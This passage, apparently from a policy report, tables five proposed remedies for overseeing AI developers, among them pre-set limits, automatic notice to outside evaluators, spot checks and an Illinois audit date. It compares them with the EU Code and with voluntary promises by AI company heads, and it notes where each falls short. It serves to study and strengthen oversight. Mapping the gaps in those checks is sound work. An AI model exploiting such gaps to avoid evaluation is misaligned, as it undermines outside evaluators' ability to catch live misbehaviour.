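No developer or law appears to have adopted all five remedies, and most existing rules contain only part of one.

| Remedy | Closest existing rule or promise | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits written in advance | The EU Code makes companies list conditions that would undermine their case for accepting a risk | The company chooses the conditions, and they need not include a limit on live misbehaviour |
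| Automatic notice to an outside evaluator | The Code requires reports of serious incidents to the AI Office; the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators access like an employee's | Notice whenever a signal crosses its limit |
| Recorded reasons for dismissing a trigger | The Code makes companies justify when they run light checks | A reason for each dismissed trigger |
| Random spot checks | No commitment or legal duty that developers have made public | The whole remedy |
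| A backstop date that no one can waive | Illinois requires a yearly independent audit from 2028 | A test of the model itself |

The promised access could eventually supply much of what is missing, especially if evaluators stay at the company continuously. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have also expressed general support for the idea. But a chief executive can withdraw a voluntary promise, and is most likely to want to when a review is going badly.

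The Illinois audit is harder to avoid because the company can't change the date. A developer could also use the audit to make the other remedies binding, by writing its limits, its notice to evaluators and its duty to record reasons into its published safety framework.
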